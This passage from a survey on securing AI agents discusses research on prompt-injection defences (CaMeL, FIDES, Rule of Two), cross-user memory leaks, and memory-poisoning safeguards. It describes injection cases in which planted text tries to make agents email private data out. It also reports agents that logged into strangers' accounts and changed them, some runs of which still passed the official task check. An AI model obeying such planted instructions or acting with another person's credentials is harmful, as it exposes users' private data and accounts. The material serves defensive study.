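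CaMeL's designers did not claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and update the policies, and users have to deal with requests for approval. Later papers have tried to make the design more practical. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) deals with its use in companies, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

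### When one protected agent instructs another

Developers increasingly have one agent delegate parts of a task to others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail at the handover between agents, even when every agent uses CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' data from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither that agent's planning model nor the coordinator's read the instruction. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction as trusted and added an email to the attacker.

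Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that some user request will open this gap if two or more such agents work together, any of their tools returns untrusted data, and the agents can pass one tool's result to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions, and the interpreter keeps all text from tool results out of the instruction channel.

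They tested the designs on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, running 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rates were 36.1%, 0.5% and zero. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no protection, which suggests that these fixed attacks are now too easy to be much of a test for the newest models.

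For a model like GPT-5.5, the loss in task completion was much larger than the remaining security benefit. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks for teams of agents, giving each agent CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

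Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all of these tests without any policies on data. Their results therefore show whether an attacker could add a step to the plan, but not how well CaMeL stops an attacker from replacing Bob's address with another.

### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a related design from Microsoft researchers, called FIDES. It uses information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. This technique labels data by trust and secrecy, and software enforces where data with each label may go.

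In FIDES, every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent derives new data from x and y, the result is trusted only if both x and y are. Its permitted readers R are the people who may read both:

$$R_{xy} = R_x \cap R_y$$

If Ann and Ben may read one note, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

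The software checks these labels before each tool call, using two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it. The permitted-flow rule allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers:

$$\text{recipients} \subseteq R_{\text{data}}$$

Kolluri and colleagues, who used the same policies, explain that an action such as changing a password has to pass the trusted-action rule, while a call that sends data out needs to pass only one of the two rules. A user can therefore deliberately send private data to someone new as long as no untrusted text has influenced the agent.

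With labels alone, an agent that read one untrusted page could do very little afterwards, because all its later decisions would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in named variables, much as Willison's design does, and leaves trusted text visible. A quarantined model can work on the hidden text.

FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because it doesn't have to commit to a plan at the start. It can read a hidden variable, but its context then becomes untrusted. It can also ask the quarantined model a question about the hidden text and restrict the answer to yes or no. A policy might let the agent act on such an answer, since one bit is too small to contain an instruction.

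### A blocked email at the clinic

Suppose a doctor asks the clinics' assistant whether a new drug is safe with a patient's current medicines. The assistant reads the patient's notes and then opens a web page about the drug. The page contains a hidden instruction to email the notes to an outside address.

| Text | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's request | Yes | Staff at her clinic |
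| The patient's notes | Yes | Staff at her clinic |
| The web page | No | Anyone |
| Anything derived from all of these | No | Staff at her clinic |

If FIDES keeps the page in a variable, the main model never reads the instruction. If the assistant instead reads the page directly, is deceived, and requests the email, the call fails the trusted-action rule because an untrusted page influenced it. It also fails the permitted-flow rule because the outside address doesn't belong to clinic staff. The software blocks the email however the attacker worded the instruction, and nobody has to recognise the attack.

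The same rules can block emails the doctor wants to send. If she now asks the assistant to send the notes to a specialist at another hospital, the software blocks the email because it can't determine whether she or the page led the assistant to choose that recipient. The software would have allowed the email if the assistant had sent it before reading the page. The permitted-flow rule allows emails to a colleague at her own clinic whether or not the assistant has read the page, so a malicious page could still cause the assistant to send one.

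### Tests of FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using the benchmark's most effective attack against that model. An ordinary agent carried out 152 real injections. FIDES carried out 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. Hiding untrusted text from the agent therefore prevented most of the attacks, but the agent sometimes chose to read that text, and only the rules then stopped it from following the injected instructions.

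This zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful against FIDES with the rules on. The researchers excluded them after checking them by hand. In general, they excluded attacks that their policies allowed, such as a Slack message that leaked nothing private, and attacks that altered only the text of an answer. They also marked a type of data as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every route the attacker would take. Real operators can't count on such complete coverage.

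The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed with no attack present.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average across the four settings falls from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of this loss comes from the model, GPT-4o, which confused variable names and sometimes read untrusted text for no reason. With o1, a model that reasons before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

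A better model can't recover all of the loss, because some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, and FIDES is designed to block the resulting payment. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. The clinics would therefore lose little from a design like FIDES if staff mostly wanted summaries, but much more if they wanted the assistant to act on whatever arrived in the inbox.

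### Asking a person to approve

When the software blocks a call, an assistant can ask the user for approval instead of abandoning the task. The user may not read the request carefully, though. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. CaMeL's designers shared this worry and called the problem user fatigue.

Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how often an agent needs approval. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed. FIDES, which uses labels and asks only when a call breaks a rule, needed 18.8 and completed about as many tasks.

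The researchers then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the model knows the labels and rules and can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action separately. If a trusted supplier's email lists ten jobs, for example, endorsing the email once might replace ten approvals. When no approvals were available, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asks. The advantage was less clear with another model, o4-mini, where Prudentia needed fewer approvals than FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8) but also completed slightly fewer tasks.

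Fewer requests may make people more careful with each one, but an endorsement permits more than an approval does. If an attacker has added an eleventh job to the supplier's email, a hurried receptionist who endorses the email also authorises that job. The tests can't measure how often this would happen, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve legitimate calls and reject malicious ones. They left the design of the approval screen to future work, although an attacker may be able to influence what appears on it.

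### Narrower agents and the Rule of Two

Another way to limit the damage is to give an agent fewer abilities. The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quoted by Conffab, argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while they and their defences rely on current language models. It focuses instead on useful agents that developers can build now, and describes designs that deliberately restrict the tasks an agent can do. CaMeL's fixed plan is one such restriction.

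Meta published a simpler test, the "Agents Rule of Two", on 31 October 2025. Under this rule, developers allow an agent at most two of three properties, which are similar to Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) writes in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta and a rule from Google's Chrome team inspired Meta's test.

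The clinics could follow such a rule by splitting their assistant into two versions. One could search patient records and send email but never read web pages or incoming messages. The other could search the web but have no access to records. This split is cheap and easy to check, but a doctor with a drug question might have to use both versions and combine the answers herself. If the software passed text between them automatically, it could recreate the gap that Peters-Gill and colleagues found.

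Memory also complicates the rule, because a session that only searches patient records can still retrieve text stored from an earlier web page. The operator therefore has to apply the rule to everything stored in memory, as well as to the tools available in the current session.

### What these designs do not stop

FIDES normally treats an answer to the user as harmless, so its rules don't check it. If an injected email makes the quarantined model produce an empty or misleading summary, the user will still see it. A planted guideline with a false dose works the same way, because the assistant can repeat the dose without taking any forbidden action. The clinics could require answers to come only from trusted text, but a genuine guideline can also be wrong or out of date.

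An attacker may also influence which of the permitted actions the agent takes. If a CaMeL plan has one branch for urgent messages and another for routine ones, text in a message can determine which branch runs, although it can't add a new one. Bhattarai and Vu likewise limit their guarantee to forbidden actions, since someone who is allowed to send email can still send a harmful message. Siu and colleagues list several properties that a secure agent needs, including that each action serves the user's task. Labels don't establish this, because they record where data came from and who may see it, not what the user wanted.

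An agent's choices can reveal private data even if it never sends the data itself. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools FIDES calls may be able to infer a limited amount of private data. Claude also revealed information through its choices when it spelled out its user's name by following links.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an attack that needs no injected instructions. The attacker gives the agent a shared page with a mixture of true and invented private records and asks it to clean up the page. If the agent refuses to delete some records, the attacker learns which ones are true. This and two similar attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items from an agent with a carefully written privacy prompt. The same agent leaked at most 3% under the attacks its designers had prepared for.

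Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share, whether or not the model detects a privacy problem. It kept leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of items, and the agent completed 72.4% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best rival. FlowSeal needs a language model to check whether an output reveals a protected record. That model works outside the conversation, so an attacker has less influence over it, but it could still be wrong. FlowSeal also doesn't try to stop prompt injection.

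All of these designs depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues treated only an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also suggest marking a document as trusted after an injection detector passes it. That would let the agent do more, but any attack that got past the detector would also be labeled as trusted. Many records have no label, and memory stores often don't reliably record where an entry came from.

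CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user and the tools are trustworthy, so they don't address attacks that come through either. Examples are malicious tool descriptions like those in ContextLeak, and a "Summarize with AI" button that submits a company's prompt as the user's own message.

### What products use

Human approval is the best-documented of these protections in products. Kolluri and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use tool and GitHub Copilot rely on it before consequential actions. In the editor Visual Studio Code, for example, Copilot's chat assistant can run read-only tools without approval but asks before using others. Without labels, such products have to use rough rules to decide when to ask, so they may interrupt users for harmless actions and miss dangerous ones.

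There is little public evidence that any major assistant used a complete design like CaMeL or FIDES by late 2026, although Microsoft has released code for FIDES. Companies have adopted narrower limits in code, usually after someone demonstrated an attack. For instance, Anthropic stopped Claude's web tool from following links inside pages it had read. Such a limit needs no labels and is easy to add to an existing product, but it blocks only one route of attack.

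## Personal data crossing between users without an attacker (measured from 2025)

One user's data can reach another user even when nobody is trying to steal it. Sometimes the cause is an ordinary programming mistake that has little to do with language models. In other cases the software works as its developers intended, but its design lets an agent use one person's records while serving someone else.

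### Mistakes in the surrounding software

In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's servers used to read a cache of user information. A cache holds copies of frequently used data so that servers don't have to query the main database every time.

besthub.dev's *How a Redis Client Bug Exposed ChatGPT Users’ Data* explains that the servers kept a pool of open connections to the cache and reused them. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply could stay in the connection. The next request on that connection, perhaps for a different user, received the leftover data. This usually caused an error, but if the data was of the expected type, the server accepted it as valid. On 20 March a change to OpenAI's system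 greatly increased the number of cancelled requests.

The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI'S Investigation Report On ChatGPT Bug* (2023). These details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. The language model was not involved. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) adds that the application's code was correct, so reviewing that code alone would have missed the fault.

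Software built for agents can have similar faults. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes tests of a live memory service that sorts a customer's agents into groups called fleets. An agent needs a certain level of trust to read another fleet's records. In the tests, an agent below that level asked for another fleet's record by its identifier and received it. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code that fetched records by identifier checked only that the agent and the record belonged to the same customer.

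An agent has to know a record's identifier to do this, and the tests stayed within one customer's account, so they didn't expose one company's data to another. If the clinics shared one account, the fault could still expose one clinic's patient data to another clinic's staff. Once someone finds the fault, the fix is to add the missing check.

### Memory that is meant to be shared

The remedy is less clear when developers share memory on purpose, which they have good reasons to do. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents and five simulated users tasks such as programming and editing spreadsheets, and let the agents learn over three rounds. Compared with no memory, a separate memory for each pair of user and agent raised the pass rate by 4.3 percentage points in the later rounds, while a single memory shared by everyone raised it by 11.5 points. Their system,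 MIXUA, which controls who may read each lesson, raised it by up to 16.3 points.

They state the rule for sharing a stored lesson e as

$$\text{Aud}(e) \subseteq G(e) \cap D(e)$$

Aud(e) is the set of user-agent pairs allowed to read the lesson. G(e) is the set for which the lesson is valid, and D(e) is the set the lesson can reach without exposing private information about the user it came from. One clinic's internal dosing unit might be harmless for another clinic to see but wrong for it to apply. A patient's diagnosis might be accurate but something the other clinic has no right to see.

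With MIXUA, at most 0.02% of checks found a planted private fact in memory that other users could read. But the agents had opened the files containing these facts in only 11% to 26% of attempts, so often there may have been nothing to leak. Users' preferences about document format, which are less sensitive, appeared in other users' memory in up to 4.8% of checks.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises the theory as treating privacy as the appropriate flow of information, given people's social roles, the purpose and the norms that apply, rather than as a simple division into public and private. For example, a doctor can properly share a patient's HIV status with a specialist who is treating the patient, but would violate the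 patient's privacy by sending it to their employer.

A list of who may open a record can't fully specify when its contents should be shared. A doctor and an assistant working for her are both entitled to read a patient's HIV result, but the assistant still shouldn't mention it in a letter she requests to confirm that the patient attended an appointment. If it did, the patient would bear the consequences despite never having used the assistant.

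*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make this distinction with facts they remember about a user. It used 10 invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each, covering subjects such as health, money, housing and relationships. The model had all of a person's facts in its context window while it wrote messages for about 45 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord.

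GPT-5 labelled which facts each task needed and which would be inappropriate to share, taking the viewpoints of three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed, so a violation in this test means sharing a fact that even the unconcerned person would object to sharing. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, which may have raised its score a little.

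The violation rate is the share of facts that a model ever reveals where it shouldn't:

$$\text{Violation@}n = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \max_{t,\; i \le n} R(y_{t,i},\, a)$$

Here A is the set of facts that are inappropriate for at least one task, t runs over the tasks for which fact a is inappropriate, and $y_{t,i}$ is the i-th of n responses to task t. R is 1 if the response reveals the fact and 0 if not. Because the formula takes the maximum, a fact counts as leaked if any of these responses reveals it. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model included. It is measured because a model that wrote blank letters would otherwise get a perfect score.

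| Model | Inappropriate facts ever revealed, five responses per task | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out more of the necessary facts than any other model. The models often picked the right subject but shared too much about it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, along with 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Telling models to be careful about privacy didn't solve this, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

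The rates in the table are higher than a user would see by asking once for each task. With one response per task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. If every task had carried the same independent risk of 0.1%, the total after 40 would have been no more than about 4%, so some of the later tasks must have led to more leaks than the first. Running the same prompts five times raised the total from 9.6% to 25.1%, so whether a particular fact leaks is partly random.

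All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and training can raise or lower the leak rates. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model had leaked about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks, while a version trained to judge disclosures by context stayed below 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it volunteer private facts, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application, even though the training data is harmless.

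CIMemories examines only the message sent to the outside recipient. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, point out that an organisation's shared agents can also pass information between its own users, through shared memory and messages between agents. Checks on final answers would miss some of this. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, report that such checks missed 41.7% of privacy violations in their tests of multi-agent systems.

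### One user's habits in another user's answer

Shared memory can also carry over information that isn't private. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang and colleagues studied what happens when an agent stores one user's reasonable instruction and applies it to another user. They wrote 34 such instructions by hand and paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent could do correctly without the stored instruction. EHRAgent, the health-record agent, ran on two hospital databases. A second agent worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where it could see every user's full conversation history. Both agents used GPT-4o.

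In one Slack example, a user accepts the agent's explanation that the "general" channel is for official announcements, so meeting notes should go to "random". Another user later asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which is "general". The agent posts it in "random" instead, and the survey reaches half as many people. In another example, a user agrees that messages with web links are usually automated and shouldn't be counted. The agent then leaves those messages out when a different user asks for a ranking by total messages.

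The stored instruction changed the later result in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on the two hospital databases and in 57.4% on Slack. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose instructions that would cause errors if reused and chose later tasks on related subjects. They call the problem "prevalent", but the tests didn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

The way the agent failed is more worrying than how often it failed. On one hospital database, 98% of the failures were wrong answers with no sign of trouble, and 2% were missing answers. A doctor will probably try again after an error message but has little reason to doubt a plausible count of patients.

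The researchers then had a language model remove personal conventions from each record before storing it. This reduced the rate from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the hospital databases, where the memory also held program code from earlier answers. For example, the model removed the sentence asking for rounded costs but left the code that rounded them, and the agent copied it.

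### Another person's password

The same kind of retrieval becomes a privacy problem when the shared records contain personal data. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues in which an agent disclosed one simulated user's information to another because the retriever searched all users' entries together. Checking who owned an entry at any one of several points prevented the disclosure.

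Few studies examine what an agent does with someone else's data once it has it. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whose Credential Is It?*, using passwords because they let an agent act as another person. The team worked in AppWorld, a simulation of apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo with 99 invented users. A shared memory held all 763 distinct logins from these users' histories, each in its own note, and the retriever returned five notes for each task.

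For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, the five notes included another user's login. Across 54 combinations of wording, search terms, retriever and number of notes, the share ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only a separate store for each user reduced it to zero.

The agents rarely used these logins. A DeepSeek model acted in another person's account in none of 60 tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. With zero cases in 60 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 5% (at 95% confidence), so the risk may be small but not negligible. AppWorld also lets an agent look up the user's own password, so it can easily avoid a doubtful one.

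So and colleagues then built a stress test to find out when agents do use a stranger's login. They took a user's correct memory and replaced the login for one app with another person's valid login. The heading above it described the logins as recorded in "my previous sessions" and said the agent could use them directly. The only warning was that the username didn't match the requester's name. Seven agents used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 tasks (80% to 94%), and changed something in the other person's account in 4 to 15 of the 35. Without any memory, none entered another person's account.

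With one stranger's login in memory, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused it in 31 of 35 tasks. When the memory also held the user's own login, misuse fell to one task for DeepSeek and none for Sonnet. When it held three strangers' logins instead of one, misuse fell to 10 tasks for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet. Agents seem most likely to misuse a login when it is the only one available and looks like the user's own.

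In one run, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with another person's saved card and passed all nine of AppWorld's tests for the task. In total, 29 runs used someone else's account and still passed the official check, which tested whether the task was completed.

### From exposure to harm

The credential study separates three events. E means that another user's login reaches the agent's context, B that the agent acts with it, and S that the other person's account changes. The probability of harm is then

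$$\Pr[S] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[B \mid E] \times \Pr[S \mid B]$$

or exposure, times use given exposure, times change given use. For DeepSeek in the stress test, exposure was certain because the researchers put the login there. It used the login in 31 of 35 tasks and changed the account in 10 of those 31, so

$$1 \times \frac{31}{35} \times \frac{10}{31} = \frac{10}{35} \approx 29\%$$

The formula assumes that an agent can get into another person's account only with a login in its context, and that the other person's data changes only through their own account. Both assumptions hold in AppWorld. They might not hold for the clinics, where a nurse could legitimately edit the record of a colleague's patient. The measure of harm also counts only changes, so it misses cases where an agent just reads a stranger's email, which was the usual result with Gmail.

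Multiplying the study's 84.7% exposure rate by DeepSeek's 31 out of 35 gives about 75%, but this is not a valid estimate of how often the agent would enter a stranger's account for an app it needs, because the two figures come from different situations. The 84.7% comes from ordinary retrieval, which often returned several logins with mixed wording or owners, whereas the 31 out of 35 comes from a memory that the researchers had arranged to be as misleading as possible. With ordinary retrieved notes, DeepSeek misused a login in at most three of 60 tasks, or 5%. According to So and colleagues, the stress test is not an estimate of how common misuse is.

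Exposure alone can still be harmful. If the exposed data were a diagnosis instead of a login, the assistant might harm the patient just by repeating it to a receptionist, even if no account was changed.

### Writing the owner's name beside the record

The stress test also showed that a small wording change could prevent most misuse. This table shows in how many of 35 tasks each agent used the other person's login.

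| How the memory presents the login | DeepSeek | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the user's record, no owner named | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| The same, with the owner's name in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| As a note about an earlier session, no owner named | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
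| The same note, with the owner named in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the owner is named. Including an earlier set of tasks for DeepSeek and Sonnet, there are 305 pairs of runs, and naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 runs to one. Misuse was only about 30% without the name, compared with 80% to 94% for the stress test's worst wording, because describing the login as a note from an earlier session had already reduced it. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Grok rarely misused the login in either version, so most of the evidence comes from the other four models.

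The agents may simply have noticed that the owner's name didn't match the username. The researchers tested this by using phone numbers as usernames. DeepSeek and Sonnet each used the wrong login in 17 of 35 tasks without the owner's name and in none with it. A general instruction to use only the requester's logins worked less well, reducing misuse of records without the owner's name from 31 to 13 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

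When the memory held only the user's own logins, naming owners in this way led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks. The researchers also tried records that began with an owner field. Agents relied on these about as much as on unnamed records, but DeepSeek still misused them in four of 35 tasks and Sonnet in three.

The owner's name also has to be correct. When every note wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek and Sonnet used the stranger's login in 13 and 19 of 35 tasks, and in 32 and 30 with the owner field. Missing names are hard to restore later. A language model with a list of users could identify the owner of only 69% of unnamed notes, and of none where the username was a phone number. The memory system therefore needs to record the owner when it stores the note, and to take the name from the authenticated session instead of the conversation. Even then, the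 name only influences which login the model chooses. The agent can still receive another user's password, which a separate store for each user would prevent.

### Secrets that no single record contains

Labelling each record works only if someone can tell what the record reveals. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where this isn't possible. Suppose a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment, mentions the booking code in another session, and in a third opens a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each session reveals little, but together they show that the user will attend counselling at that clinic on that date. The agent might then mention this in a packing list or a message to a landlord, where nobody needs to know it.

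The researchers built a benchmark called MemJoin with 288 invented cases of this kind. They used language models to verify that the full history revealed the secret but no single session did. Six memory systems each stored the sessions in order and retrieved up to five items for a later, ordinary task. The researchers told the model that wrote the answer not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret (the service, the place and the date, all linked to the right person).

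| What the model received | All the needed details present | Answers that state the secret when they are | Cases disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100% | 14.4% | 13.9% |
| MemGPT | 100% | 10.8% | 11.1% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| SimpleMem | 81.5% | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| MemoryBank | 98.4% | 10.8% | 8.7% |
| LangMem | 60.2% | 13.8% | 5.9% |
| The full history | 100% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| No history | 0% | Not applicable | 0% |

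LangMem appears safest mainly because it often failed to give the model one of the details. When all the details were present, the model stated the secret about as often as with A-Mem. A memory system that retrieves more reliably could therefore disclose more.

The connections between records matter as well as the details in them. In a separate test, the researchers removed shared identifiers and other linking clues but left the service, place and date visible. This could change whether the model stated the secret. A filter that checks each record for sensitive words would give the same result for both versions.

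The percentages come from tests of fairly weak assistants. The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B without its reasoning mode, and with the six memory systems it completed the later task in only 13.5% to 20.1% of cases. Of the answers that completed it, 2.5% to 8.1% stated the secret, so a more capable model might disclose less. But it might also be better at putting the clues together, and the researchers tested no model with more than 31 billion parameters.

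All the clues in a MemJoin case come from one user's sessions, so the results don't measure how often an agent would combine facts from different people. But a memory pooled across clinics would contain more clues to combine, and the patient would have supplied few of them.

Users can't be expected to prevent this by watching what they type. In *Ghost of the past*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 people in China, most of them the age of students or recent graduates, about the memory of AI assistants. Only five understood long-term memory before the researchers explained how it worked. After the explanation, 37 could foresee that an assistant might infer private information from several past inputs.

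## Controls on what is stored, retrieved and deleted (from 2025)

Few people can foresee what an agent will infer from its memory, so the memory system has to protect them. Most defences available by 2025 screened the text entering a session or checked the agent's actions, which left the stored records unprotected.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains why defences that check one session at a time miss memory poisoning. The injection looks like a normal write and its later use looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both. If the clinics' assistant saves a false laboratory address on Monday and emails a test result to it on Thursday, the outside text appears only in Monday's session and the harmful action only in Thursday's. Labels that restrict actions could block Thursday's email, but only if the memory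 system saved the label "untrusted" with the address. Labels also don't stop the assistant from keeping a patient's record that the clinics should have deleted a year ago.

### Storing less

Data minimisation means storing only the data that a purpose requires, so that the rest can't leak from memory. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) applies this to shared workspaces, which store task settings, generated code and version history but never conversations, the model's reasoning or logs of tool calls. A colleague can run the finished work on new data without seeing what its author typed. The clinics could save a program that counts patients by age and discard the doctor's messages about one patient. This suits work that ends in a program or report, but not an assistant whose users want it to remember what they said.

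A system that has to keep text can redact the sensitive parts. Lin and colleagues describe MemPrivacy, which replaces sensitive passages with typed placeholders on the user's own device. "Maria Novak has started dialysis" might become "PATIENT_1 has started TREATMENT_1". The list linking placeholders to real values stays on the device, so the company running the cloud memory doesn't receive it. The model can still use the information that a patient has started a treatment.

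Redaction works only if the software finds every sensitive passage. It would work poorly on secrets like those in the MemJoin tests, which no single record contained. Redaction can also make the memory less useful, because a model given only TREATMENT_1 can't warn a doctor about drugs to avoid during dialysis.

### Source labels, quarantine and confirmation

The memory system also needs to record how much to trust what it saves. Lin and colleagues cite PASB, a test in which a user makes a claim in one session and researchers question the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less. A source label such as "claimed in an email from outside the clinics" would preserve some of the doubt, if the system keeps the label when it summarises the record.

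Attackers may try to remove the label by having a trusted tool repeat the claim or by planting several records that agree. TMA-NM, another 2026 design in the same survey, therefore ties a record's authority to its authenticated source, even after the record is rewritten, unless someone explicitly endorses it. However, in a study by Karunanidhi, also cited there, stronger penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy under attack but could also exclude legitimate evidence. A patient's email about an allergy comes from outside the clinics, but a doctor would want the assistant to consider it.

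Quarantine lets a system set aside a doubtful record without immediately accepting or rejecting it. The *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* keeps contested content in a separate "Flagged Bin". Agent Memory Guard, a tool from the security non-profit OWASP, can allow, redact, quarantine or block a record, according to Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*. Vectorize's rival product, Hindsight, dropped quarantine. Someone has to review the quarantined records, and the agent has to work without them in the meantime.

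The system can also ask the user, who may know whether the laboratory has moved. A "yes" in the chat is weak evidence of consent, since attacks that waited for a "yes" succeeded more often against the agent OpenClaw than attacks that gave immediate commands. A confirmation screen would be safer if the memory software produced it and it showed the exact record and its source.

### Scoring memories before saving them

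Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry, which combines a policy for saving memories with an optional screen at retrieval. They tested three versions of the policy. The simplest asks a language model whether the information will be useful. In the middle version, the model gives each candidate memory scores between 0 and 1 for the trustworthiness of its origin (o), its reliability (r), its future usefulness (u) and its type (t). An instruction scores 1 for type and a fact scores 0. Ordinary code then calculates

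$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad\qquad V = t\,(1 - o)$$

and saves the memory if U, its usefulness, is above 0.4 and V, its vulnerability, is below 0.6. An instruction in an untrusted email has t = 1 and o = 0.2, so V is 0.8 and the code rejects it.

The formula is much weaker against false facts. Their type score is 0, so V is 0 whoever sent them. If the model rates a false fact as essential but completely unreliable, U is 0.6 and the code saves it. A changed email address, one of the paper's examples of an attack, has a type score of 0.1 and can be saved in the same way. This may partly explain why the middle policy still admitted at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

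Under the strictest policy, a model scores each memory on seven items, including whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A bad enough score on this last item rules out the memory, whatever its other scores. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. The retrieval screen checks saved memories again and drops those that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information or contain instructions from an untrusted source.

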